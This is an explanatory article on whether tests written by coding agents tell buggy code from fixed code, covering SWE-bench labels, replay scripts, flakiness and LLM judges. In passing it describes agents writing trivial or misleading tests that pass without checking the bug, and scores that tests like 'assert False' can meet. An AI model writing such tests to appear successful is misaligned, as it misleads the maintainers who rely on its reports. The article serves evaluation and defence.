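# Do tests written by coding agents tell buggy code from fixed code, and how to check

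## What a test shows when it is run on buggy and on fixed code

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or Gemini CLI, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison treats running code as the agent's defining ability, because an agent that can run its code can keep revising it until it works.

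Coding agents are often asked to repair bugs. The agent reads a description of the problem, changes the program and runs a test to see whether the change worked. Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, advises users to supply a check of this kind because the agent then keeps working until the check passes. If the test already passed before the agent changed anything, its passing afterwards is no reason to think the bug is gone. Running the same test on the code from before the repair and on repaired code shows whether the results differ.

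### The parts of a repair

A repair begins with a bug report, a written description of something the program does wrong. Projects on the code-hosting site GitHub keep bug reports as "issues", and developers submit fixes as pull requests, sets of changes that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. The buggy version, also called the base commit, is the code before any repair. The reference fix is the repair made by the project's own developers. Studies of repair call the code with that fix the fixed version and treat it as the standard of correct behaviour. A candidate patch is a proposed repair, usually written by an agent, that may or may not be correct.

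A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the outcome, usually with an assertion, a statement that raises an error if a condition is false. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes a benchmark of real repair tasks, includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The bug report showed that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers' test calls `kernS` on that text and asserts that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. On the buggy version, the call crashes before the assertion can compare anything, which also counts as a failure. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) counts a test as failing if its run throws any error, and as passing otherwise.

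The expected value in that assertion is the test's oracle, the standard for deciding whether the output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys possible sources of oracles: a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, the general knowledge that programs should not crash, or a person who knows what the software is for. Running a test compares the program with the oracle but does not check the oracle itself, so passes and failures produced by a wrong expected value look like any others.

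### One function and four tests

Suppose that a shop's software contains a function `discount(total)`, which should take 10% off orders of 100 or more. The buggy version takes the 10% off only above 100:

```python
def discount(total):
    if total > 100:          # the reference fix changes > to >=
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

A customer who spends exactly 100 pays full price, and the bug report complains of this. Here are four tests that somebody might write:

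- T1 expects `discount(50)` to be 50.
- T2 expects `discount(100)` to be 90.
- T3 expects `discount(100)` to be 100.
- T4 expects `discount(99.5)` to be 99.5.

A test either passes or fails on each version of the code, so running it on the buggy and fixed versions has four possible outcomes.

| | Passes on the fixed version | Fails on the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the buggy version** | Fail-to-pass (T2): the result changes in the direction the repair should produce | Fail-to-fail: no sign of the repair either way |
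| **Passes on the buggy version** | Pass-on-both, or pass-to-pass (T1, T4): no evidence of the repair | Pass-to-fail (T3): the test and the reference fix contradict each other |

T2 gives the desired fail-to-pass result, which shows that it distinguishes the buggy version from the fixed one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) claims no more than that for such a result. The failure on the buggy version might have had some cause other than the bug, such as a missing file. The test might also cover only one instance of a wider requirement. A patch that made `kernS` return the right answer for the one text in the bug report, but crash on every similar text, would pass the assertion quoted above. A fail-to-pass result also doesn't guarantee that the test would accept a different but equally good repair. OpenAI describes a developers' test from scikit-learn,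 a machine-learning library, that requires a deprecation warning with an exact wording that is not in the bug report.

T1 and T4 correctly test behaviour that the bug did not affect. An order of 50 should cost 50, and it did both before and after the repair. Their passing shows that the repair did not break this behaviour, but gives no information about orders of exactly 100. Mündler and colleagues describe pass-to-pass tests written in response to a bug report as valid and well formed, but unrelated to the bug.

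T3 is worse than uninformative. It looks almost the same as T2 and calls the function on the same input, but its oracle is the output of the buggy code, so it treats the bug as correct behaviour. An agent that wrote T3 would see it pass while the bug remained and fail after the right repair. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) classifies an agent's passing check as misleading when the buggy version also passes it and the developers' fix does not. Regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken working features, rests on what Barr and colleagues call an implicit assumption that the previous version can serve as an oracle for existing functionality. That assumption is reasonable for orders of 50, but wrong for the behaviour described in the bug report.

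A pass-to-fail result counts against the test when the second version is the reference fix, because the developers are presumed to be right. If the second version is an untried candidate patch, the same result may mean that the patch has broken something.

Fail-to-fail tests are the least useful, because the two results alone don't show why the test failed. The test may misspell the function's name or have the wrong expected value, such as 85 for `discount(100)`. A sound test can also fail on both versions if it checks for something that the fix does not provide, or if the machine lacks a component that the test needs.

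### Discrimination depends on the pair of versions

A test is discriminating if its result differs between the two versions of the code being compared. The same test may discriminate between one pair of versions but not another, so calling a test discriminating only makes sense when the pair is specified.

A test discriminates between the buggy and the fixed `discount` only if it runs the function on an input where the versions behave differently and its assertion accepts one of the two outputs and rejects the other. Here the versions differ only on the input 100. T1 and T4 never use that input, so no assertion could make them discriminate, even though T4 looks like a careful edge-case test because it comes within half a unit of the boundary.

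Even with the right input, a test can miss the bug if its assertion is too weak. A test that called `discount(100)` and asserted only that the result was a number would pass on both versions. In a similar example from Xu and Wu, an agent edits a date-formatting routine that handles locales wrongly, then writes a test asserting that the output is a string. That test would have passed before the edit too, because the routine already returned a string.

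For the same reason, coverage cannot show whether a test tells buggy code from fixed code. Coverage is the share of lines that a test executes, and studies of generated tests often report it for the lines that the fix changed. Every call to `discount` makes the comparison on the changed line, so T1 has complete coverage of the change. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour that the change affected.

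Suppose instead that an agent's candidate patch replaces `total > 100` with `total >= 99`. An order of 100 then gets its discount, as the bug report asked, but an order of 99.5 wrongly gets one too.

| Test | Buggy version | Fixed version | Candidate patch (`>= 99`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: `discount(50)` is 50 | pass | pass | pass |
| T2: `discount(100)` is 90 | fail | pass | pass |
| T3: `discount(100)` is 100 | pass | fail | fail |
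| T4: `discount(99.5)` is 99.5 | pass | pass | fail |

T2 no longer distinguishes the fixed version from this patch, but T4 does. The verdict on a test can therefore change when the fixed code is compared not with the buggy code but with another version, either an incorrect patch or a copy of the correct code with a deliberately planted fault.

### What pass-on-both tests are for

T4 in the last table works as an ordinary regression test. It gave no evidence that the bug had been repaired, but it caught a repair that broke something else. Projects accumulate such tests because later changes can break features that work today. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison considers a comprehensive test suite by far the most effective protection against that.

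For any given bug, most tests in a mature project pass on both the buggy and the fixed code. Mündler and colleagues counted the results of existing test suites before and after real bug fixes in popular Python projects. An average suite had about 123 tests, of which 117 passed on both versions, 5 failed on both and 1.5 went from pass to fail. The average number of fail-to-pass tests rounded to zero. If an existing test could detect a bug, developers would probably have fixed it before a user reported it. With each fix, developers added an average of 2.0 fail-to-pass tests and 0.9 pass-on-both tests. Since careful human developers also write pass-on-both tests when they repair a bug, finding one among an agent's tests is not a sign of a fault, but its pass is not evidence that the bug was repaired. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations report separately whether tests reproduce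 the bug and whether existing behaviour is preserved.

### From developers' tests to agents' tests

Most of this research uses labels from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for repair. *SWE-bench* collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. It split each pull request into its tests and its solution, and ran the tests on the base commit, first without the solution and then with it. It then compared the two logs and gave each test one of four labels: `FAIL_TO_PASS`, `PASS_TO_PASS`, `PASS_TO_FAIL` or `FAIL_TO_FAIL`. It discarded tasks that had no `FAIL_TO_PASS` test or that would not install or run, which left 2,294.

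Only two of the labels count in the scoring. The `FAIL_TO_PASS` tests check whether a patch addresses the issue, and the `PASS_TO_PASS` tests check whether it has broken anything that worked before. The median task has one `FAIL_TO_PASS` test and 51 `PASS_TO_PASS` tests. An agent sees the issue and the code but not these tests, and its patch counts as a solution only if they all pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) still applies this rule unchanged, and *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) uses the same two labels for bugs that its designers injected into video games.

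In SWE-bench the developers' tests are the measuring instrument and the agent's patch is the thing measured. Mündler and colleagues turned this around. They gave the agent the issue and asked for tests, then ran those tests on the buggy version and on the version with the reference fix. In their notation, a test *s* reproduces an issue in a codebase *R*, which a patch *X* resolves, if

exec(*s*, *R*) = F and exec(*s*, *R* ∘ *X*) = P,

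where *R* ∘ *X* is the codebase after the patch, and F and P stand for fail and pass. A set of tests succeeds if at least one of them goes from fail to pass and none of them fails on the patched code. By this standard T2 succeeds alone or in the company of T1 and T4, while adding T3 spoils the set.

Whether agents' tests can tell buggy code from fixed code matters in practice. SWE-bench scores only the final patch and, as Xu and Wu note, ignores the checks an agent runs along the way, even though the agent relies on those checks to decide when to stop. Outside a benchmark, a new bug comes with no reference fix or hidden developer tests. The maintainer has only the project's old tests, which the buggy code usually passes already, and whatever tests the agent supplies. There are many such cases. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on a dataset of agents' work on GitHub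 that contains 2.7 million pull requests.

Some advice to users now includes this comparison. Willison recommends having the agent write the test first and confirm that it fails, because skipping that step risks "building a test that passes already". Anthropic's course page *Give Claude a feedback loop* gives the same advice for bug fixes and adds that the test should fail for the expected reason. A test of one example can pass on a patch that handles only that example, so the page overstates the case when it calls a test that predates the fix, and that the agent could not rewrite, "proof the bug is gone". Running the test before the fix does rule out T1, T3 and T4 as evidence of the repair, because all three pass on the unrepaired code. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must find and fix bugs without a bug report, requires the agent to write, for each bug it has fixed, exactly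 one test that fails before its patch and passes after it.

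## How to replay a test on both versions

An agent that writes its test before changing the program can run it on the buggy version immediately. When the test and the fix arrive together, somebody has to restore the old program and run the new test on it. Contributors to Drupal, a system for building websites, did this by hand for years by uploading an extra patch that contained only their tests and was expected to fail. Drupal's *Test-only changes* describes the button that replaced those patches. It starts a job that reverts every changed file except the tests and then runs the changed tests. The job should fail, and a pass means that the tests do not cover the bug.

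### The procedure

A replay has six steps:

1. Make a clean copy of the code for each version in the comparison.
2. Separate the test-only patch from the agent's changes to the program.
3. Add the test-only patch to each copy, and change nothing else.
4. Run the same command in each copy, with the same versions of the language, libraries and services.
5. Reset the copies and repeat the runs, to catch flaky tests, whose results change although the code has not.
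6. Record each result as a pass, a failure or no usable verdict.

Xu and Wu build every version in a fresh container, an isolated file system with its own installed software, started from the image in which the agent worked. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs agents' tests on many patches, also resets the code between runs so that leftover files and caches cannot affect the next result. Suppose a test creates a customer account and fails if the account already exists. If it runs first on the fixed version and then on the buggy version with the same database, it will pass and then fail whatever the code does, so it will look like a fail-to-pass test.

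### Separating the tests from the repair

The test-only patch holds the agent's test files and whatever they need to run, such as sample data. Copying the agent's whole working directory would also copy its repair, which would remove the bug from the "buggy" copy. T2, which expects `discount(100)` to be 90, would then pass there and be mistaken for a pass-on-both test. In the copy with the reference fix, the agent's edits would overwrite the developers' edits or conflict with them, so the run would no longer test the reference fix.

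To sort the files, Xu and Wu compare each changed path with the project's conventions for where tests belong and with a list of files the agent created. The test-only patch includes edits to existing test files and any temporary files that a test reads. If the agent only ran an existing test, the patch is empty, but Xu and Wu still replay the command because the agent chose that test to check the repair.

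Lu, Wang and colleagues avoid the sorting by having agents submit their test script and its supporting files in a separate temporary directory, without changing the project's existing files. The evaluation copies the submitted files into each version, which also prevents conflicts with the developers' own tests. This suits a benchmark that asks only for tests, but in ordinary work a new test usually belongs among the project's other tests, and the agent may have to edit a shared file to add it.

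Some files are hard to classify. For example, a test may need a new entry in a configuration file that the program also reads. Drupal lets developers name non-test files that the job should leave in their changed state. But if one of these files contains part of the repair, the buggy copy will be partly repaired.

### What each version adds

The run on the buggy version shows whether the test could have detected the bug. The run on the candidate patch shows whether the pass the agent saw can be reproduced on the code under review. Agents often keep editing after a test passes, so that pass applies only to an earlier version of the code. Xu and Wu therefore save the state of the files at every test command and replay the test on that exact state. The run on the reference fix shows whether the test also accepts the developers' solution.

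For a test that passes on the candidate patch, the other two versions give four combinations:

| Buggy version | Reference fix | Meaning of the pass on the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The test detects a difference that both repairs made |
| Fail | Fail | The test depends on details of the candidate |
| Pass | Pass | The candidate has preserved old behaviour; no evidence about the bug |
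| Pass | Fail | The test contradicts the developers' fix |

You need the reference fix to detect the case in the second row. For example, the candidate patch from earlier replaces `total > 100` with `total >= 99`, and a fifth test, T5, asserts that `discount(99.5)` is less than 99.5. T5 fails on the buggy version, which charges the full 99.5, and passes on the candidate, which gives a discount, so it looks as good as T2 if you compare only those two versions. T5 also fails on the reference fix, because an order of 99.5 should not get a discount.

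Here the candidate is wrong and T5 requires the incorrect behaviour. A test can also depend on the details of a correct candidate, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the agent made up. Xu and Wu call both kinds candidate-specific and warn that, as acceptance tests, they would reject correct alternative fixes. In their experiment, 370 of the 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy version and passed on the candidate were candidate-specific. Some of these may fail on the reference fix because the developers' repair is incomplete, or because the bug report allows several behaviours and the developers chose one. A failure on the reference fix is therefore a reason to read the test before throwing it away.

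### Pass, fail or no usable verdict

Mündler and colleagues count any error as a failure. Lu, Wang and colleagues add a third outcome for runs that don't settle the matter. In their notation, for a set of tests *T* and a codebase *R*,

exec(*T*, *R*) ∈ {P, F, ⊥}.

P means that the run finished and every test passed. F means that the run finished and at least one test failed because of the program's behaviour, and failed consistently. The symbol ⊥ covers everything else, including time-outs, missing output and failures of the machinery around the test. If *p* is the reference patch, the score for reproducing the bug is

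*g* = 1 if exec(*T*, *R*) = F and exec(*T*, *R* ∘ *p*) = P, and *g* = 0 otherwise.

The third outcome matters when something unrelated to the code goes wrong in only one of the runs. If the database server is down during the run on the buggy version but up during the run on the fixed version, a record with only pass and fail shows a failure followed by a pass, and the test counts as reproducing the bug. With the third outcome, the first run is recorded as ⊥, so *g* is 0.

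Studies treat these unresolved runs differently when they calculate percentages. Suppose an agent writes tests for 100 bugs, and 40 of its test suites reproduce the bug while 20 give no usable verdict. Lu, Wang and colleagues would keep the 20 in the denominator and report 40%, whereas leaving them out would give 50%. Keeping them is safer for comparing agents, since otherwise an agent could raise its score by writing tests that do not run. Xu and Wu study how much evidence a passing check provides, so they leave out checks they could not compare across versions. These made up 9.9% of all the checks they recorded, enough to affect comparisons with other studies' percentages.

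### Flaky tests

Even developers' tests can be unreliable. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks because some of the developers' tests failed on their own fix or would not run properly. In Django, a web framework, requests sometimes returned a server error even though the fix had not touched the related code. In SymPy, slow tests timed out.

A chance failure is most misleading on the buggy version, where it can make a pass-on-both test look like a fail-to-pass test. For example, a test that is unrelated to the bug and fails at random in one run out of ten has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of failing on the buggy version and passing on the fixed one if each version is run once. If the test has to fail all three runs on the buggy version and pass all three on the fixed one, the probability drops to about 0.07% (0.1³ × 0.9³). This assumes that the runs are independent. If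 a test fails only around midnight, repeating it within the same minute won't expose the problem.

Xu and Wu replay each check once on each version. If the replay on the candidate disagrees with the result the agent originally saw, they label the check flaky and exclude it from the analysis. They found only 15 flaky checks among 3,730, but their rule detects flakiness only on the candidate. The imaginary test above would usually pass both times on the candidate, so a single chance failure on the buggy version would make it seem to tell the two versions apart. Lu, Wang and colleagues replay a test if its results are inconsistent on any version, and give no credit if the inconsistency persists.

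### Scoring a suite or a single test

Agents often submit several tests at once, and *g* describes the whole suite. If the suite passes on the fixed version, every test in it passes there, so any test that failed on the buggy version went from fail to pass. When every run ends in a pass or a failure, *g* = 1 is therefore equivalent to the condition Mündler and colleagues use, which is that at least one test goes from fail to pass and no test fails on the fixed version.

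The suite T1, T2 and T4 meets this condition, and it would still get *g* = 1 with fifty more tests like T1. A suite score strictly penalizes tests that contradict the reference fix, but it does not depend on how many tests pass on both versions.

Flakiness also affects suites more than single tests. Suppose a suite has twenty tests that have nothing to do with the bug, and each fails at random in 1% of runs. The chance that at least one fails on the buggy version is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, and the chance that all of them pass on the fixed version is 82%. If the suite runs once on each version, it has about a 15% chance of getting *g* = 1, compared with about 1% for a single test of the same kind.

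Recording each test separately avoids both problems. The useful figures are the number of fail-to-pass tests, the number that pass on both versions and the number that fail on the fixed version. The share of fail-to-pass tests is a poor measure of a suite, because deleting T4 from the suite above would raise that share from one in three to one in two while removing the only test that catches the `>= 99` patch.

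Even a single test can contain assertions that don't detect the bug. A test function might assert that `discount(50)` is 50 and then that `discount(100)` is 90. It counts as one fail-to-pass test, although only the second assertion exposes the bug. If the order were reversed, the `discount(100)` assertion would fail on the buggy version and the `discount(50)` assertion would never run there. Lu, Wang and colleagues keep the failing assertions in their logs and can replay tests one by one to find which assertion determined the suite's result.

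### Checking a repair when there is no reference fix

For a new bug, the maintainer has only the buggy version and the candidate patch, which are enough to rule out tests that already pass on the buggy version. A test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the candidate distinguishes the two, but its expected value might still be wrong, so somebody has to compare that value with the bug report. T5, for example, expects a discount at 99.5, but the report is only about orders of exactly 100.

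*Improve the test-only job workflow* (Long, 2023) gives the shell script behind Drupal's button. The script lists the changed files with `git diff --name-only`, a command in the version-control system Git, and sorts them by path. It then restores the target branch's version of each non-test file the contributor edited or deleted, removes any non-test files the contributor added, and runs each changed test file separately.

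The 2023 script has two problems worth avoiding in other scripts. First, it restores files from the latest state of the target branch, which may have changed since the contributor started, so the result can mix old and new code. Second, it returns the exit status of only the last test file it runs. If an earlier file fails as it should and the last one passes, the job turns green, and the contributor may conclude that the tests miss the bug.

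The following recipe does the same for a small Python project that uses the test runner pytest. It takes the buggy version from the commit where the agent started and keeps the two versions in separate directories.

```bash
BASE=a1b2c3d      # the commit where the agent started
CAND=agent-fix    # the branch with the agent's repair and tests

# Make a clean copy of each version
git worktree add --detach ../buggy "$BASE"
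git worktree add --detach ../candidate "$CAND"

# Add only the changes under tests/ to the buggy copy
git diff --binary "$BASE" "$CAND" -- tests/ > ../test-only.patch
git -C ../buggy apply --index ../test-only.patch

# Run the same tests three times in each copy
for copy in ../buggy ../candidate; do
  for run in 1 2 3; do
    git -C "$copy" restore .
    git -C "$copy" clean -fdxq
    (cd "$copy" && python -m pytest -v tests/test_discount.py)
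    echo "$copy, run $run: exit code $?"
  done
done
```

The `restore` and `clean` commands undo whatever the previous run changed or left behind. They keep the agent's tests because `--index` registers those files with Git. The `-v` option prints a separate result for each test. An exit code of 0 means every test passed, and 1 means at least one failed. Any other code means pytest could not complete a normal run, for instance because it found no tests, so the run gives no usable verdict.

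The recipe works for projects that run straight from their source directory. If a project has to be installed or built, each copy needs its own installation. Otherwise both runs may load the same installed program, and the test will pass in the buggy copy because it is actually testing the repaired code. The diff also misses any file the agent never committed, such as sample data in a folder that Git ignores.

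Software can replay tests while the agent is still working. In one arm of Xu and Wu's experiment, the program that ran the agent replayed each new passing check on the buggy version and told the agent the result. If the check also passed there, the message said that the check did not distinguish the two versions. If it failed there, the message confirmed the difference but added that "one check does not establish complete correctness". If the replay gave no usable verdict, the message called the pass unverified. The replays took a median of 11 seconds per repair attempt, about 3% of the total time.

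### Requiring only that the test fail on the buggy version

Some graders run tests only on the buggy version. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Its 150 tasks were written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, and it grades whether a maintainer would merge the agent's work, including its tests.

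Its "classical" criterion runs hidden tests on the agent's finished code and requires them to pass. The "reverse-classical" criterion runs the agent's submitted tests on the base commit and requires them to fail. For each task, the maintainer decides which criteria are blockers. Failing a blocker reduces the task's score to zero, while failing any other criterion lowers it only partly. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, applies the same scoring rule to larger tasks.

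The reverse-classical criterion can be checked automatically with little compute, and it catches an agent whose tests all pass on the unrepaired code. But a failure on the base commit doesn't show that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test, although Lu, Pan and colleagues present the criterion as a check of this. A test that expected `discount(100)` to be 85 would meet the criterion, and so would a test consisting only of `assert False`. If the grader treats the suite as failing when any test in it fails, one such test is enough for the suite to meet the criterion, even if every other test passes on both versions.

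Running the same tests on the candidate patch would expose both of those examples, because they fail there too. FrontierCode has a separate criterion that runs a shell command and requires it to succeed. If that command runs the agent's tests on the agent's code, it completes the comparison. T5 would get through both checks, and only running it on the reference fix would expose it.

Replaying a test on all three versions still does not show why it failed on the buggy base commit. If the agent and the developers both fixed the bug by adding a function with the same name, a test that only imports that function will fail on the base commit and pass on the other two versions, without checking what the function does.

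## Tests that fail on the buggy code for the wrong reason

A test can go from fail to pass without checking anything about the bug. Suppose the developers repair `discount` by moving the comparison into a new function, `qualifies(total)`, which returns true if an order gets the discount. An agent that has seen this fix writes T6:

```python
from shop import discount, qualifies

def test_small_order():
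    assert discount(50) == 50
```

T6 makes the same assertion as T1, which passes on both versions. But the buggy version has no `qualifies`, so Python raises an `ImportError` on the first line and never reaches the assertion. On the fixed version, the import works and the test passes. T6 is therefore a fail-to-pass test, although it never tries an order of 100.

### How a crash looks like a detected bug

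A crash unrelated to the bug can make a test seem to detect it only if the crash happens on the buggy version and not on the fixed one. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 unsuccessful tests by cause. One run failed because it looked for a script at a path where it did not exist, and another because pytest did not recognize a command-line option. Errors like these usually stop a test on both versions, so running it on the fixed version exposes them. But if the fix adds the missing file, the test can crash on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one without checking the bug. The same can happen if setup code creates an object with an option that only the fixed version accepts.

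A script that treats every non-zero exit code as a failure can't tell these crashes from failed assertions. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang et al., 2025) used such a script to select tasks for repair benchmarks. It ran the developers' tests before and after the reference fix in 1,030 automatically built environments and found 778 fail-to-pass results. Manual inspection rejected 60 of them, and in all 60 the test suite could not run before the fix. One came from the Python library attrs, where the tests import a new function, `to_bool`. Before the fix, pytest stopped at the import and ran no tests. After the fix, all 21 tests passed.

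Reading the exit code more carefully helps only a little. For T6, pytest returns 2, which the recipe in the previous section treats as no usable verdict. If the agent moves the import inside the test function, the same error makes pytest return 1, as a failed assertion would.

In compiled languages, one undefined name can make many tests fail at once, because the compiler rejects the code before any of them runs. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) covers eight languages and classifies each test result only as pass or fail. In its Python tasks, an average of 2.2 of the developers' 3.9 tests go from fail to pass, compared with 75.8 of 76.1 in Rust and 18.2 of 18.2 in C++. Kusama and colleagues take the high overall share as a sign that most of these tests directly distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code, but compilation errors could produce the same pattern.

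### Three tests that a script accepted

*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 489 tasks from three earlier repair benchmarks. In the test-generation task, the agent gets the bug report and the code with the fix applied, and has to write tests for the reported problem. The agent can therefore see any names the fix introduced. The evaluation then runs the tests on the code without the fix and with it.

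A conventional script scores the two runs by their exit codes. Guan and colleagues compare it with SWE-Judge, a language-model agent that runs the tests, reads the logs to find out why they failed and reviews the test code against the bug report and the developers' tests. It awards up to two points for the review and two for the runs:

| Points | Code review | The two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assertions are meaningless or unrelated to the bug | Tests pass on the buggy version or cannot run |
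| 1 | Right direction, but imprecise or limited to one scenario | Tests fail on the buggy version for an imprecise reason, such as an import or setup error, or still fail on the fixed version |
| 2 | Tests check the core behaviour and the main scenarios | Tests fail on the buggy version because of the bug and pass on the fixed version |

Guan and colleagues describe three tests that got full marks from the script but not from SWE-Judge. The first is for Ansible, a tool for automating server administration. The agent's test file imports `set_multipart_encoding`, a function that exists only after the fix, so on the buggy version the file stops before any test logic runs. The test does distinguish the two versions, but only by whether the function exists. Guan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the test has "zero discriminative power" because any version from before the fix would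 fail it. Its assertions may even be good, but the import error kept them from running against the old behaviour.

For Vuls, a vulnerability scanner, the agent changed an existing test to call `convertToModel()`, which is identical in the buggy and fixed versions. The bug was in a different file. The test passed on both versions, so a correctly working replay would have rejected it without a judge. Guan and colleagues don't explain why their script gave the test full marks, and the case is poor evidence that scripts need a judge.

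In the coreutils task, the bug affected filenames that were not valid UTF-8. The developers tested two checksum modes, CRC and SHA256, while the agent tested only CRC. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent's test failed for the wrong reason, but its coverage is incomplete, so a repair that worked only in CRC mode would pass it.

### How far to trust the judge

Guan and colleagues ran the test-generation task with six models, and the share of tasks with full marks ranged from 33.3% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six models' tests received lower review scores in a separate end-to-end task, where the agents also had to set up the environment and write the repair. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell from 91% to 69% of the available points. Guan and colleagues suggest in one place that models write trivial tests to finish quickly, and in another that attention runs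 out late in a long task, but their experiment does not separate these explanations.

Human annotators checked 201 of SWE-Judge's test-generation verdicts and confirmed 99.5% of them. In 173 of these cases the judge's verdict differed from the script's, and the annotators agreed with the judge every time. But they read the judge's score and reasoning before deciding, so they could have accepted a plausible mistake. A second researcher checked 48 of the 946 annotations across all tasks without seeing the first verdict, and found one discrepancy.

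The judge was also more lenient than the three cases suggest. In one analysis, Guan and colleagues treated the script as correct and counted half marks from the judge as a pass. On test generation, the judge had a false-positive rate of 35.2% (accepting tests the script had rejected) and a false-negative rate of 0.2% (rejecting tests the script had accepted). The judge can pass even a test that fails on the old code only because a name is missing. In a task from Flipt, a server written in Go, the agent's tests failed on the old code because the compiler could not find a field called `cfg.Version`. SWE-Judge gave the tests three points out of four, taking off one for the imprecise failure.

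Some published scores do not match the rubric. The Vuls test got one point out of four, although it passed on the buggy version and checked an unrelated function, either of which should have scored zero. The coreutils test also got one point, but it should have earned three if it failed because of the bug and passed after the fix, as the account implies.

A judge can also accept tests that fail on the buggy code for the wrong reason. One task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, was to raise a limit on search queries. The agent's tests checked that a constant existed and that a setting appeared in a configuration file. Both checks failed on the old code, and SWE-Judge gave the runs full marks, although the tests checked for the text of the change rather than its effect on searches.

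SWE-Judge normally receives the reference fix. When the fix was withheld, average scores rose by 2.3 percentage points for test generation and by 18.4 points for the repairs in the end-to-end task. Replacing the judge's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 lowered the share of test-generation tasks with full marks only slightly, from 39.9% to 37.2%, but the two models could still disagree about individual tests.

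### Separating crashes from detected bugs

An easier remedy is to require a failed assertion. The prompt in *DPIAgent* (2026) requires the failure to come directly from the bug, for example as an `AssertionError`, not an `ImportError` or `SyntaxError`. *AsserT5* (2025) evaluates a model that writes assertions. It uses only developers' tests that fail with an assertion error and replaces the failing assertion with the model's. The rest of the test already runs on the buggy version, so a new failure must come from the new assertion.

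As a general rule, though, this would reject some good tests, such as the developers' `kernS` test from SymPy, which fails with the same crash as in the bug report. It would also accept `assert hasattr(shop, "qualifies")`, which fails with an assertion error on the buggy version but checks only that a name exists. The type of error matters less than whether the bug report describes the failure. *Issue2Test* (2025) therefore sorts failures by type and also checks whether the failing assertion matches the report. A language model making that comparison can be wrong, as SWE-Judge can.

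Another option is to count crashes separately. Xu and Wu label a check "not comparable" if it crashes on the buggy version because it imports something from the agent's own repair. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) has a separate "error" class for tests that never reached the program, for instance because their setup crashed or an input file was missing. Lu, Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule and give unresolved runs no credit. If import errors count as unresolved, even a good test of a new function gets no credit.

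A stub can recover some of the lost information. A stub is a minimal stand-in for missing code, and here it would supply `qualifies` in the buggy copy so that the test can run. The choice of stub affects the result, as three tests that import `qualifies` show:

| Test | Buggy version, no stub | Stub returns `None` | Stub returns `total > 100` | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T6: `discount(50)` is 50 | import error | pass | pass | pass |
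| `qualifies(150)` is true | import error | fail | pass | pass |
| `qualifies(100)` is true | import error | fail | fail | pass |

Only the last test detects the bug, but without a stub all three look the same. The stub that returns `None` shows that T6 doesn't detect the bug, but it makes the test of 150 look useful, because `None` is wrong for every order that should get a discount. The stub that copies the old rule classifies all three tests correctly. When the fix has moved or renamed existing behaviour, the stub should therefore reproduce the old behaviour under the new name.

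Software can find the names that a stub has to supply. *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists the names in the program files and in the test files, before and after a change. Names that are new in both lists are the ones that the change introduces and the tests use. These names can be given to agents as hints, but an evaluator could also use them to decide what to stub. Somebody still has to write the stub, and in a compiled language its types must also match. None of the scoring rules described here includes this step, so its value is untested.

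### When the task is a new feature

When the task is to add a new function, almost any test of it will fail on the old code, which shows only that the function was missing. Suppose one test of `to_bool` checks that it turns "yes" into true, and another checks only that it can be called. Both fail on the old code with the same import error, but only the first would catch a function that always returns false.

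A direct test of a new function has to use its name, so the import error is not a fault in the test. Jiang and colleagues found import or attribute errors on the old code in 276 of their 634 feature tasks, and kept those tasks because such errors are normal when a feature adds new code. Guo and colleagues recommend removing such tasks from repair benchmarks, since a correct solution that gave the function a different name, `to_boolean`, would fail. Their objection applies when the developers' tests are used to grade somebody else's code, but not when an agent writes tests after seeing the finished feature, as in SWE-Cycle.

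SWE-Judge's rubric is harsh on these tests. A Go test that mentions `cfg.Version` cannot compile without that field, so no assertion about the field, however good, could have earned the runs the second point. The instructions in *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, are more lenient and count a failure caused by a missing feature as useful if it is clearly distinct from a syntax, collection or setup failure. In Python, telling these apart requires reading the error message, because a missing function often shows up as a collection failure.

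Some features add no new names. In one *Issue2Test* example, from the documentation generator Sphinx, an existing setting was supposed to affect one more section of the output. The old code ran but produced the wrong text, so the assertion failed. That failure is as informative as it would be for a bug. When a feature does add names, running the test on deliberately incomplete versions of the feature would reveal more than running it on code that lacks the feature.

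### What an exit-code reward encourages

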